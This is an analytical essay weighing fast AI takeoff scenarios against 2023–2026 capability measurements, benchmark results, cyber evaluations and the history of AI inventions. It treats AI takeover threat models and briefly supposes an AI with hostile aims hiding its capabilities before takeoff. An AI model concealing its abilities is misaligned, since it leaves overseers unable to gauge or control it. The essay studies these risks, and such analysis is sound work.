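# Which fast AI takeoff scenarios the record to 2026 counts against, and which it leaves open

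## The fast-takeoff scenarios and what each predicted

An AI takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence goes from roughly human-level to far beyond human ability. A fast takeoff lasts from hours to about a year or two. *AI Takeoff*, a reference entry on the forum LessWrong, defines the end point as an AI capable enough to control the fate of civilization, and uses "soft takeoff" for a rise that takes years or decades.

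Many accounts of a fast takeoff depend on AI research automation, in which AI systems do some or all of the work of AI researchers and engineers, including writing code, running experiments and finding better algorithms. If AI systems can do this work, each improvement in AI may help produce the next, and the number of human researchers limits the pace less than it used to.

Tom Davidson, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, pointed out in the *Takeoff speeds report* (2023) that a faster takeoff leaves less time between the first clear evidence of danger and the point of no return, and less time to study systems that resemble the dangerous ones. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* raises a similar concern about laws and institutions, which work on far longer timescales.

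So far, people can observe only the run-up to a possible takeoff, and the fast-takeoff scenarios differ a good deal in what they imply about those years.

### Speed, continuity and concentration

Speed is how long the takeoff lasts. A discontinuity is a jump in level far out of line with the earlier trend, and continuity is the absence of such jumps. The size of a discontinuity is the number of years the same gain would have taken at the earlier rate. If scores on a test rise by two points a year and then by twenty in a single release, that is a ten-year discontinuity. Concentration is the degree to which the rise happens inside one project while everyone else stays behind.

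Progress can be fast without being discontinuous or concentrated in one project. Firearms improved from the slow and inaccurate arquebus to the musket and then the rifle. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?*, an essay on the confusion between fast and discontinuous progress, notes that the pace rose dramatically during the industrial revolution without any one leap. Nuclear weapons did arrive in a jump, even with an enormous, well-funded effort, because a chain reaction does not occur until many parts are in place. The economist Robin Hanson expected machine labour to make the world economy double every month to every year, as Yudkowsky reported in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), compared with around every 25 years at present. In Hanson's scenario, growth is very fast but spread across the whole economy, and no single project pulls away.

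The usual vocabulary combines three distinctions: how fast takeoff is, whether progress is continuous, and whether a small group or many projects drive it. *Takeoff speeds* (Christiano, 2018), for example, opens by contrasting a breakthrough within a small group ("fast takeoff") with a continuous, distributed acceleration. A faster takeoff is more likely to be concentrated in one group because other projects have less time to catch up, but this is not part of the definition.

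Whether progress looks continuous also depends on what one measures. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an Astral Codex Ten blog post about the debate, describes a hypothetical AI whose effective IQ triples every year. The growth rate is constant, but somebody publishes a minor paper in the year the AI goes from 5 to 15, while society changes completely in the year it goes from 66 to 200.

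Davidson's 2023 model shows most clearly how a takeoff can be continuous and still fast. It defines takeoff as the period from when AI could readily do 20% of cognitive work to when it could readily do 100%. The *Takeoff speeds report* weights each task by what people earned from it in 2020, and "readily" means that organisations could profitably adapt AI to the task within a year of trying. The percentages therefore include work that AI could do but firms have not yet handed over to it. This period starts well before human-level AI, and so earlier than takeoff as usually defined. Davidson treated the step from human-level AI to superintelligence separately, and guessed that it would take less than a year.

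In the model, ability rises smoothly with effective compute, which is training computation multiplied by the efficiency gains from better algorithms. Davidson's best guess was that the 100% system needs 10,000 times the effective compute of the 20% system. More spending, better chips and better algorithms all increase effective compute, and AI does a growing share of the research. Automating 20% of the cognitive tasks in AI research would make it about 1.3 times as fast, and automating 40% would make it about 1.8 times as fast. In Davidson's simulations, this feedback shortens the whole interval by a factor of about 2.5.

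Davidson expected effective compute to grow more than fivefold a year during the interval, and thought a hundredfold possible. A 10,000-fold gap would close in a little under six years at the first rate and in two years at the second. Assuming that human-level AI arrives by 2100, Davidson gave a 50% chance to an interval under three years, about 25% to one under a year, and about 20% to one over ten years. These odds include some allowance for jumps that the model leaves out. Assuming purely continuous progress, Davidson still gave about a 15% chance to an interval under a year.

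The three-year estimate does not deserve very much trust, and Davidson said the same about his numbers. It depends mostly on how much more training computation AI needs to go from doing 20% of today's tasks to doing all of them. Human brains are only about three times the size of chimpanzee brains, which might suggest that a tenfold increase is enough. But the gap could be much larger, because AI may be far better suited to some tasks than to others. Machines have taken over most of the work that people did in 1700 by methods that came nowhere near replacing people altogether, and AI could do the same with the first 20% of today's tasks. The model also leaves out any shortage of training data. Its main lesson, that a smooth trend can be steep, does not depend on the exact figure, so a smooth trend in the record does not rule out a fast takeoff.

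### A short history of the idea

In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, and Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. In that passage he gave no timescale and predicted nothing about the years before the first such machine.

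Eliezer Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson debated AI takeoff in blog posts in late 2008 and made opposing predictions. Yudkowsky, an AI theorist whose institute then hoped to build a self-improving AI, predicted a local rise in capability, which they nicknamed "foom", on a timescale of "weeks or hours rather than years or decades". *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later review of the debate, quotes his prediction in full. Hanson expected many AIs, their owners and the surrounding economy to improve together by trading with and copying one another.

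Yudkowsky's post *Hard takeoff*, from December of that year, contains the mathematical core of the argument. A constant effort that yields constant improvement gives a straight line, y = m·t. If the improvement feeds back into the effort, then dy/dt = m·y, which gives the exponential y = e^(m·t). Yudkowsky inferred that an AI rewriting its own methods should either run out of improvements quickly or explode, since only a finely balanced law of diminishing returns would keep it at a pace comfortable for humans. A reader rightly objected in the comments that m can take any value. With a small m, the same equation describes a savings account, so the feedback determines the shape of the curve but not how fast it rises.

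Five years later Yudkowsky restated the problem with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. The reaction depended on k, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron produced. When k was below 1, the reaction died away. In Fermi's pile k reached 1.0006, and the neutron count doubled every two minutes. If k had been the same without the small share of neutrons that arrive with a delay, the count would have doubled every tenth of a second. Someone who only extended the earlier graph would have missed the change. Crossing the threshold changed the growth rate, but the neutron count still rose continuously, though very fast.

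The philosopher Nick Bostrom discussed fast takeoff in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). According to *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to the relevant chapter, Bostrom wrote the rate of change in intelligence as optimization power (the effort going into improving a system) divided by recalcitrance (the difficulty of improving it). After a point he called the crossover, most of the effort comes from the AI itself. In the book, a fast takeoff takes minutes to days, a moderate one months to years, and a slow one decades or centuries. Much of what people now call fast would have counted as moderate by those definitions. Bostrom thought a fast or moderate takeoff likely, partly because a new human-level AI could buy more hardware or read the whole internet. The guide asks why, if those steps help so much, developers would not already have taken them on the way to human level.

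Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, defined the disagreement in terms that economic statistics could settle. In a slow takeoff, world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. Even a slow takeoff would therefore include four years of growth averaging about 19% a year. Christiano argued that people can usually build a slightly worse version of something before they can build the thing itself, and that a slightly worse version of superhuman AI would already transform the world. Even so, he put the chance of a fast takeoff at about a third.

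In the debate published as Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), Yudkowsky accepted that precursors would exist but denied that they would matter much. AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, shared most of its technology with earlier programs but still broke the trend in playing strength. Yudkowsky expected world GDP to "stay on trend up until the world ends abruptly".

### Four scenarios

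Out of this history come at least four different stories, and it helps to keep them separate because the evidence treats them very differently.

In the sudden-insight scenario, a small team finds one key idea and quickly reaches superhuman AI with little computing power. Yudkowsky spoke in the debates of "a brain in a box in a basement", and guessed that a desktop computer from 2008, or perhaps even 1996, could run a mind about as smart as a human's. In Bostrom's version, AI might go from below human level to far above it when programmers find a single insight that has long eluded them. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2*, from 2018, replies that human intelligence is too complex for AI to plausibly be just one idea away from it. Steven Byrnes more recently restated the scenario in a new-paradigm version, in which the key idea comes from outside language models, so trends in language models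 would not be evidence for or against it.

In the no-prior-impact scenario, superhuman AI arrives before weaker AI has had any notable effect on the economy. The usual explanation is that deployment lags behind capability. Regulators can keep self-driving cars off the road for years after they work, companies may prefer improving their best system to selling it, and an AI with hostile aims might hide what it can do. What the scenario predicts depends on what counts as a notable effect. Yudkowsky's remark about GDP is compatible with a very large AI industry, as long as total output stays near its trend. Such an industry would contradict a stronger version of the scenario, in which weaker AI earns almost nothing. Davidson gave about a 15% chance that AI would add less than $3 trillion a year to the world economy before some AI could disempower humanity. That sum corresponds to automating only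 about 6% of cognitive tasks.

In the threshold-jump scenario, AI built by scaling known methods abruptly gains general ability when it passes some level. The main argument for this scenario comes from evolution. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* says that the steps from rhesus monkey to chimpanzee and from chimpanzee to human each roughly quadrupled the number of neurons, but only the second led to mathematics and spaceships. Christiano answered that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for science or technology, so a small change could release a large unused potential, whereas AI companies work on usefulness all the time and would leave no such potential unused. Yudkowsky replied that the human case still proves that some modest design changes can open up many domains at once. They disagree about whether developers who are looking for generality will find it piece by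 piece.

The research-feedback scenario applies Good's argument to the automation of AI research. It predicts that progress will accelerate sharply once AI does AI research, because better AI then builds better AI. Christiano accepted this loop but expected AI that is mediocre at improving AI to come before AI that is great at it, which would make the acceleration gradual. The acceleration could still be abrupt if the tasks left to humans hold back progress until the last of them is automated.

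| Scenario | What should appear in the years before takeoff | What would be surprising if it were true |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden-insight | Progress that waits on ideas; many incompatible designs; small teams able to lead without much hardware | Steady gains from more computing power and many small improvements, with the largest spenders in front |
| No-prior-impact | Little revenue or adoption; economic growth on trend | Widespread, profitable use of AI that is still below human level overall |
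| Threshold-jump | Limited or shallow gains from scaling, then a leap in many abilities at once | General ability that stays on trend through the levels where the leap should have come |
| Research-feedback | In the gradual form, faster progress as AI does more of the research; in the abrupt form, nothing distinctive until AI does nearly all of it | AI doing nearly all the research for some time, with no acceleration |

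One author may hold several of these scenarios at once. *Hard takeoff* alone covers self-improvement, a critical threshold, a sudden windfall of hardware and the role of insight, and in 2021 Yudkowsky complained that readers treated each illustration as essential to the whole position. A failed forecast by Yudkowsky about small teams is therefore evidence about the sudden-insight scenario, but much weaker evidence about research feedback.

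### How an observation bears on a scenario

*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* judges each prediction by how surprised a believer in either view would have been by what happened. The likelihood ratio makes this comparison exact by dividing the probability of the observation under one hypothesis by its probability under another.

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a large AI industry had a 10% chance of appearing before superhuman AI under the no-prior-impact scenario and an 80% chance under a gradual alternative. If the industry appears, the odds of no prior impact against the alternative should fall by a factor of eight. Someone who started at even odds should move to 1:8, or a probability of about 11%. Someone who started at 90% for no prior impact should move from 9:1 to 9:8, or about 53%. The two can still reasonably disagree after updating by the same factor.

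An observation counts against a scenario if it is less likely under that scenario than under the alternatives. It refutes the scenario only if it would be impossible under it. For example, a single sale would refute the claim that no AI company will earn anything before superhuman AI, but hardly anybody claims that. More often, an observation makes the strong form of a scenario very unlikely but leaves open a weaker form that already allowed for it.

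We can multiply the ratios from two observations only if neither observation would have led us to expect the other. Two such observations, each with a ratio of one to eight, give a combined ratio of one to sixty-four. High revenue at AI companies and high spending by their customers are nearly the same fact, so we should count them only once.

If a scenario concerns only what happens after AI has taken over AI research, its supporters and opponents can expect the same things of the years before. If both sides give the large AI industry an 80% chance, the likelihood ratio is one, so seeing that industry emerge neither supports the scenario nor counts against it. This is different from saying that anything might happen, since someone who spreads their bets evenly loses support relative to a rival who predicted the right outcome. Yudkowsky wrote in 2008 that "our present life is no good indicator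 of things to come". If that holds for the abrupt form of research feedback, then decades of smooth progress by human researchers are no evidence against it, and useful observations begin only when AI does a substantial share of the research.

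## Capability measurements and the search for sudden jumps

If the threshold-jump scenario is right, test results should show a leap in many abilities at once. A single test is a poor way to look for that leap because its scores have a floor and a ceiling. Models can improve for years while scoring close to zero, pass through the middle of the range in a few months, and then stay near 100% however much better they get. Two widely used measures reduce this problem by placing easy and hard tasks on a common scale.

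### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI is a research organisation that tracks AI progress. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many benchmarks, the standard tests for AI models, into one number per model. It uses item response theory, a statistical method that lets examiners compare pupils who sat different papers. Each model has a capability C. Each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α, which determines how sharply scores rise as models get better. The expected score is

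score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))).

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. If α(C − D) rises in equal steps from −3 to −1, 1 and 3, the score goes from 5% to 27%, 73% and 95%. Capability rises steadily, but someone who follows only that benchmark would see a surge in the middle.

A computer fits all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, so that the formula matches the recorded scores as closely as possible. A model from 2023 and one from 2026 may have no informative test in common, but models released between them took both older and newer tests, and this overlap places all the models on one scale. If a model's general ability jumped, it would score higher than expected on many benchmarks at once, and its C would be far above the line through its predecessors.

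No such jump in level had appeared by late 2025, but the rate of progress had increased. On Epoch AI's index, which put Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, the best models gained about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 a year afterwards. Cotra (2026) reports in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that, on Anthropic's own version of the index, progress inside the company was about twice as fast in the year to October 2026 as in the year before.

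### METR's time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's ability by how long the tasks it can do take people. Its staff time skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then run AI models on the same tasks. For each model, they fit a curve relating its chance of success to the logarithm of the time people needed. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length, in human time, at which the curve gives a 50% chance of success. METR (2026) clarified that the horizon is the amount of human labour the model can replace half the time, not how long the model can work on its own. The model usually finishes much sooner than a person would.

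| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5 to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

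The first five rows come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), a revision that expanded the task set from 170 to 228 tasks. The last row comes from Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026).

METR first estimated in March 2025 that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The revised data give the same figure for the whole period, but a doubling time of 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for those since 2024. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, April 2026) gives personal estimates of the current doubling time, which Kokotajlo lowered from five and a half months to four and Lifland from five and a half to four and a half. After METR's update in November 2026, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reported a doubling time of 3.6 months and a horizon of about a working week for recent models, including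 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

A doubling every 3.6 months is about a tenfold increase a year, compared with about threefold on the old trend. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay on the revised data, had already reported the tenfold pace early in 2026. It predicted that the pace would slow that year or the next, once developers could no longer raise their spending so quickly on reinforcement learning (training by trial and error, with rewards for success), but the pace had not slowed by November.

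Here too, progress sped up without a sudden jump. The largest increase between consecutive models since early 2025 is the last one in the table, where the time horizon grew by a factor of about 2.25. That is 1.2 doublings, which would take nearly five months at the rate of one doubling every four months. The two models came out two and a half months apart, so Opus 4.6 was only about two months ahead of the trend. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) wrote that he had thought much more reinforcement learning, and training runs much bigger than GPT-4's, could plausibly bring an eight-hour horizon by August 2025. He reported that developers did scale up both and that progress was perhaps 50% faster than its historical rate, but that there were no very large jumps.

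The time-horizon scale is uneven. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the data without assuming that each tenfold increase in human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. In the refitted data, difficulty hardly rises between tasks that take people about 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. GPT-4's horizon was at the bottom of this flat range, so part of the rapid rise after GPT-4 is an artifact of the scale. But the correction makes later growth more impressive, because the twelvefold increase from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.6, in just under a year, was entirely above the flat range.

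The human times are uncertain as well. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a blog post by ErnestScribbler (2026), allowed for failed human attempts and for tasks that nobody had completed. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation. A systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same amount does not change the doubling time, so the trend is more trustworthy than any single horizon. The reanalysis could not test whether METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people. If it did, the doubling time could be wrong too.

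By 2026 the larger difficulty was that METR was running out of hard tasks. Only 31 of the 228 tasks would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those and estimated the rest. The interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, which is more than three and a half doublings, or over a year of progress at the four-month rate. A jump of six or nine months at the top of the range could therefore easily have gone unnoticed.

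*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks in its November update, but still found measurement getting harder. Some of the new tasks depend on judgement, including two described in Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its researchers considered none of the results useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments less well than people did. The smooth curve describes work that a computer can check and is a much weaker guide to other work.

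### Measuring a jump in years of progress

AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, developed the usual method of measuring a discontinuity by studying older technologies. Its researchers took a quantity with a long record, such as the longest bridge span in the world, and fitted a line or an exponential curve to the data from before a suspected jump. They then compared the new level with the level that this trend predicted for the same date:

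size in years = (observed level − predicted level) / earlier progress per year.

For an exponential trend, the levels in the formula are logarithms.

By 2020 AI Impacts had found ten events that each equalled more than a century of earlier progress on at least one measure, and 53 that were smaller or less certain. The ten included the first transatlantic telegraph in 1858, the first non-stop transatlantic flight in 1919 and a superconductor discovered in 1987 that worked at much higher temperatures than any before it. Nuclear weapons were the most extreme case, with a jump in explosive power per kilogram equal to about 7,000 years of earlier progress, although the researchers found no clear jump in explosive power per dollar. Large jumps do happen, but whether an invention counts as one depends on the measure. We cannot use the ten cases to estimate how often to expect a jump, because the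 researchers looked for likely examples.

Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave to selected organisations in April 2026, is the best candidate for a jump in recent AI. Anthropic described it as a leap in finding and exploiting software flaws. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) tested this by combining about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into a cybersecurity version of the capabilities index. Scores had followed a straight line since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of that line (90% interval 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead of it (1 to 5 months).

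Mythos Preview's jump of seven months, or about 0.6 years, is tiny next to the historical cases. But the same number of years brings a much larger change in a field that moves this fast. If time horizons double every four months, ten years of progress is thirty doublings, or a factor of about a billion. A jump of only two years would multiply the horizon by 64, taking it from a working week to more than a working year. Jumps of a year or two therefore matter for fast takeoff, though AI Impacts would hardly have recorded them. Even when jumps that small are counted, Mythos Preview's was moderate, equivalent to a factor of 3.4 in time horizon, and Epoch AI established it only for writing exploits.

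The evidence on finding flaws was weaker, though it looked more dramatic. Across 21 large organisations, reports of serious vulnerabilities exceeded the 2025 average by 142% in April and 262% in May. But Anthropic had also provided up to $100 million in usage credits for the search, and older models might have found many of the same flaws on that budget, so the rise could have come from increased spending rather than a jump in capability. In curl, heavily audited software that its maintainers had already checked with other AI tools, Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms.

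The episode also shows that a test's maximum score can hide a real difference between models. Early comparisons put Mythos Preview level with GPT-5.5, partly because they used an unfinished version of the model and partly because both models scored near the maximum on the available tests. The gap became visible only when harder benchmarks came out. If the leap in the threshold-jump scenario took place above the range of existing tests, the first sign of it might be perfect scores that reveal little about it.

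### Abrupt results on single tasks

Some results from 2026 look like sudden jumps. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) builds simulated company networks and tests whether a model can break into them without human help. Its hardest network, Zero Energy, has strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, while GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run, all with their cyber safeguards off. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) counts eleven successes in eleven runs for GPT-6 Astra and twelve in twelve for GPT-6.2 Astra.

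The same change of model looks quite different on tests with more gradations. The security company Irregular gave GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra problems on real software and hardware. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the success rate rose from 14% to 63% on the easy problems, from 15% to 30% on the medium ones and from 17% to 39% on the hard ones. Neither model solved any of the "elite" problems. These are large gains for one generation, but GPT-5.6 Sol already solved some of the problems and GPT-6 Astra still failed most of the difficult ones.

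Simple arithmetic explains much of the contrast. If a task has n steps that must all succeed, and a model gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others, it completes the task with probability pⁿ. Suppose the error rate per step halves with each new model, which is steady exponential improvement.

| Error rate per step | Success on a 10-step task | Success on a 100-step task |
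|---|---|---|
| 8% | 43% | 0.02% |
| 4% | 66% | 2% |
| 2% | 82% | 13% |
| 1% | 90% | 37% |
| 0.5% | 95% | 61% |
| 0.25% | 98% | 78% |

If each model tried the 100-step task a dozen times, the first two would probably fail every time and the model four generations later would probably succeed nearly every time, even though no step involved a breakthrough.

We can apply the formula to The Last Ones, an earlier AISI network with 32 steps. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reported that an early version of Mythos Preview completed it in 3 of 10 attempts and a later version in 6 of 10. If the steps were independent and equally hard, reliability per step rose from 96.3% to 98.4%. As we would expect from this, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* found continued improvement on single challenges and a bigger advance on long simulated attacks.

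This arithmetic shows that a sudden success need not come from a sudden gain in ability, but not that Zero Energy was such a case. Twelve successes in twelve runs are compatible with a true success rate of about 78%. If GPT-5.6 Sol's true rate was 5% and the attack took a hundred steps, the error rate per step had to fall from about 3% to 0.25% to reach 78%, a large drop for one generation. Real steps are also not independent. A model can notice a mistake and try again, or a single step, such as discovering an unknown flaw, may block every attempt until some model can do it. Such a blocking step would be a real threshold, though only for a particular skill.

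The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, shows a similarly steep climb on ordinary paid work. It gives AI agents real freelance projects and measures how often the result is at least as good as a human professional's. This too is an all-or-nothing score, because a partly finished project gets no credit. The best agent scored 2.5% when the index was introduced, and in November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2. The odds of success therefore rose from about 1:39 to about 7:10, a 27-fold increase, which is equivalent to doubling every two to three months. Anthropic's comparison put both GPT-6 Astra and its own Claude Opus 5.5 at about 21%, so the models did not go straight from 2.5% to 41.3%.

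A simultaneous leap in many abilities would be evidence for the threshold-jump scenario, but GPT-6 Astra did not show one. Although it went from no successes to a perfect record on Zero Energy, it made partial progress on Irregular's problems, failed most freelance projects and had a time horizon close to the existing trend.

### What training on benchmarks does to the evidence

All of these measures share the weakness that developers know which tests matter and train for them. *State of play of AI progress*, an essay in the AI research newsletter Interconnects, describes the popular benchmarks as training goals. Training on the test questions themselves would be improper, but companies can spend thousands or millions of dollars on new questions that look nearly identical. *How to game the METR plot* makes the same complaint about time horizons. In the range that mattered most when it appeared,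 METR had only 14 tasks, mostly in cybersecurity and machine learning, and OpenAI had openly worked on both. One or two extra successes would noticeably lengthen a model's time horizon.

According to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of exploiting known flaws in a web browser's code, but 39% on a version rebuilt from flaws of the previous three months. The 61-point gap suggests how much exposure to the original flaws during training might have raised the first score. The newer flaws may also be harder, so exposure may not explain the whole gap.

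Scores on a single benchmark shoot up once several companies start training for it. Targeted training probably makes an average over many benchmarks smoother, though, because companies take up one field after another and their budgets grow steadily. The smoothness of the Epoch Capabilities Index may therefore partly reflect a steady supply of money and training data. Someone who believes in a threshold could expect years of such improvement before the arrival of a general ability that makes targeted training unnecessary. To that extent, the smooth trend is almost as likely under the threshold-jump scenario as under a gradual one, so it does little to distinguish them.

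This argument holds only in part. Training for benchmarks is a clear example of the constant work on usefulness that led Christiano to expect gradual progress. The Interconnects essay concludes that AI researchers solve the fields they concentrate on, and that the gains only sometimes generalise to other fields. If generality accumulates through many such efforts, it may never appear suddenly. Freelance projects and newly discovered software flaws are better evidence than older benchmarks because they are harder to prepare for. Models have improved quickly on these too, but from a lower level.

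### A threshold still ahead

Defenders of the scenario can reply that AI has not yet reached the level at which they expect the jump. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, gave the best-known version of this argument in 2022, calling the jump a "sharp left turn". In his account, some AI eventually begins to generalise far outside its training. It then masters fields such as physics, bioengineering and psychology without specific practice in each, much as humans took up science without having evolved for it. His main concern was that the AI's good behaviour would not generalise as well as its abilities. On this view, smooth progress among systems that depend on targeted training is weak evidence about a system that no longer depends on it.

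A second defence requires no new mechanism, only that each increase in computing power start to add more ability. Suppose that each tenfold increase in effective compute currently adds one standard deviation of human ability, and that four standard deviations separate an ordinary professional from the very best. If effective compute grows fivefold a year, as Davidson expected, a tenfold increase takes about 1.4 years, and AI would take nearly six years to cross that range. If each tenfold increase added four standard deviations near human level, the crossing would take only 1.4 years. In practice, this would be close to the threshold-jump scenario, but without any discontinuity. The bends in both measures since 2024 show that slopes can change. They do not show that each tenfold increase in effective compute now adds more ability, because spending and training methods changed at the same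 time.

How strongly the record counts against these defences depends on where someone expected the threshold to be. Suppose that in 2023 someone saw a 50% chance of a jump somewhere between GPT-4's horizon of 3.5 minutes and a horizon of 2,000 hours, or one working year, and thought it equally likely at each of the fifteen doublings in between. By late 2026 models had passed about nine and a half of those doublings without a jump. If a jump was coming, the chance of getting that far without it was about 37%, so this person's belief in a jump should fall from 50% to about 27%. Someone who expected the jump as soon as AI could write working programs or hold a conversation should give up that view almost entirely. The record has barely tested the view that the jump comes when AI reaches the level of the best scientists.

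However, the late version stops predicting anything about the years before takeoff if its believers raise the threshold each time a model passes it. They would make a more useful commitment by naming the ability they expect to jump, and METR's judgement tasks are a natural candidate. If progress is gradual, the first AI-designed evaluations that METR's researchers find useful should be few and mediocre, with many good ones coming later. A sudden move to consistently excellent designs, together with similar jumps on unrelated tasks that nobody had trained for, would be the kind of evidence that the scenario has so far lacked.

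## The history of AI inventions and the single decisive insight

The sudden-insight scenario is partly a claim about how inventions happen, so we can compare it with how past advances in AI came about. In Yudkowsky's "brain in a box in a basement", the missing idea is one last piece of deep mathematics. Bostrom thought a small group or even one person could find the final idea if the right design turned out to be simple. Readers still disagree about whether either man thought such a discovery was the most likely route or only meant it to illustrate how fast a takeoff could be.

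In its strong form, the scenario implies that the decisive idea needs little computing power, produces results almost at once and puts its discoverers far ahead of everyone else. The transformer, the scaling recipes and the reasoning models are among the most important inventions behind today's AI, and none of them met all three conditions.

### The transformer

Nearly all large language models are transformers, a type of neural network that eight researchers at Google introduced for machine translation. Earlier translation systems mostly read a sentence one word at a time, and each step had to wait for the one before. A transformer processes all the words at once. For each word, it calculates how relevant every other word is and combines their information in proportion. This mechanism, called attention, already existed, but nearly all earlier systems that used it also processed words one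 at a time. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) dropped the word-by-word processing.

"Attention Is All You Need" reports results for two transformers. The larger one trained in three and a half days on one machine with eight graphics processors. It scored 28.4 in English-to-German translation on BLEU, which measures how closely a translation matches human ones. The best earlier system, which combined several models, scored 26.4. The smaller transformer scored 27.3 after twelve hours of training, with about 4% of the computation used for that earlier system. Of the major inventions in recent AI, the transformer began most like the sudden-insight scenario, because a small team with cheap hardware achieved an immediate improvement.

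But the improvement was two points on a translation test, and other teams soon had the same design. In May 2018, *Accelerating Neural Transformer via an Average Attention Network* described transformers that its authors had trained on a single gaming graphics card, using open-source code. By October, Medina and Kalita, two researchers at the University of Colorado, had modified the design and reported a new best result in *Parallel Attention Mechanisms in Neural Machine Translation* (2018).

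General ability came years later and took far more computation. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, nearly 900,000 times as many as the larger transformer of 2017. OpenAI built GPT-4, so inventing the transformer had not even given Google a lasting lead.

### Scaling recipes

A developer with a fixed computing budget must choose between a larger model and more training data. The computation C is roughly 6ND, where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model) and D is the number of word fragments in the training text. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published scaling laws, formulas that predict a model's error from N, D and C. They recommended putting most of any additional computation into a larger model. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind corrected this advice, finding that N and D should grow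 in equal proportion. A developer with 100 times the computation should therefore train a model ten times as large on ten times as much text. AI researchers call this the Chinchilla recipe, after the model DeepMind trained with it.

The recipe can be stated in one line, but finding it took more computing power than a desktop computer has. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (Byrnes, 2026) suggests two reasons for the delay: the mistake mattered little until models became very large, and exposing it took many expensive training runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson et al., 2025) estimates that the correction reduced the computation needed by a factor of 3.7 at typical 2023 compute budgets, but made almost no difference at the much smaller budgets that Kaplan's team had studied. DeepMind published the recipe, so rivals could use it as soon as they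 read the paper. It is harder to establish when each of them did, because for many models it is unclear which recipe the developers followed.

### Reasoning models

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model. Such a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, and its developers use reinforcement learning to reward the steps that lead to correct answers. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025) estimates how much training computation GPT-4o, o1's likely predecessor, would have needed to match o1's test scores. The estimate comes from a curve relating training computation to test scores for OpenAI's non-reasoning models.

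Reasoning training improved results on a test of PhD-level science questions by about as much as using nine times the training computation would have. Other comparisons gave factors between 1 and 100, with a central estimate of about ten. This was a large gain for little extra training, since reasoning training had probably added less than 20% to the training computation. But part of the gain requires more computation each time the model is used. Extended thinking made Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 10 to 20 times as much text per answer, and about half of that model's gain came from the longer thinking rather than from the training. About a tenth of the benchmarks showed essentially no improvement, and a test of creative writing showed very little.

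Reinforcement learning on language models also depended on earlier scaling, because a developer can reward correct answers only if the model already produces some. Millidge's *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) argues that the method began to work partly because ordinary training had made the models good enough to succeed occasionally.

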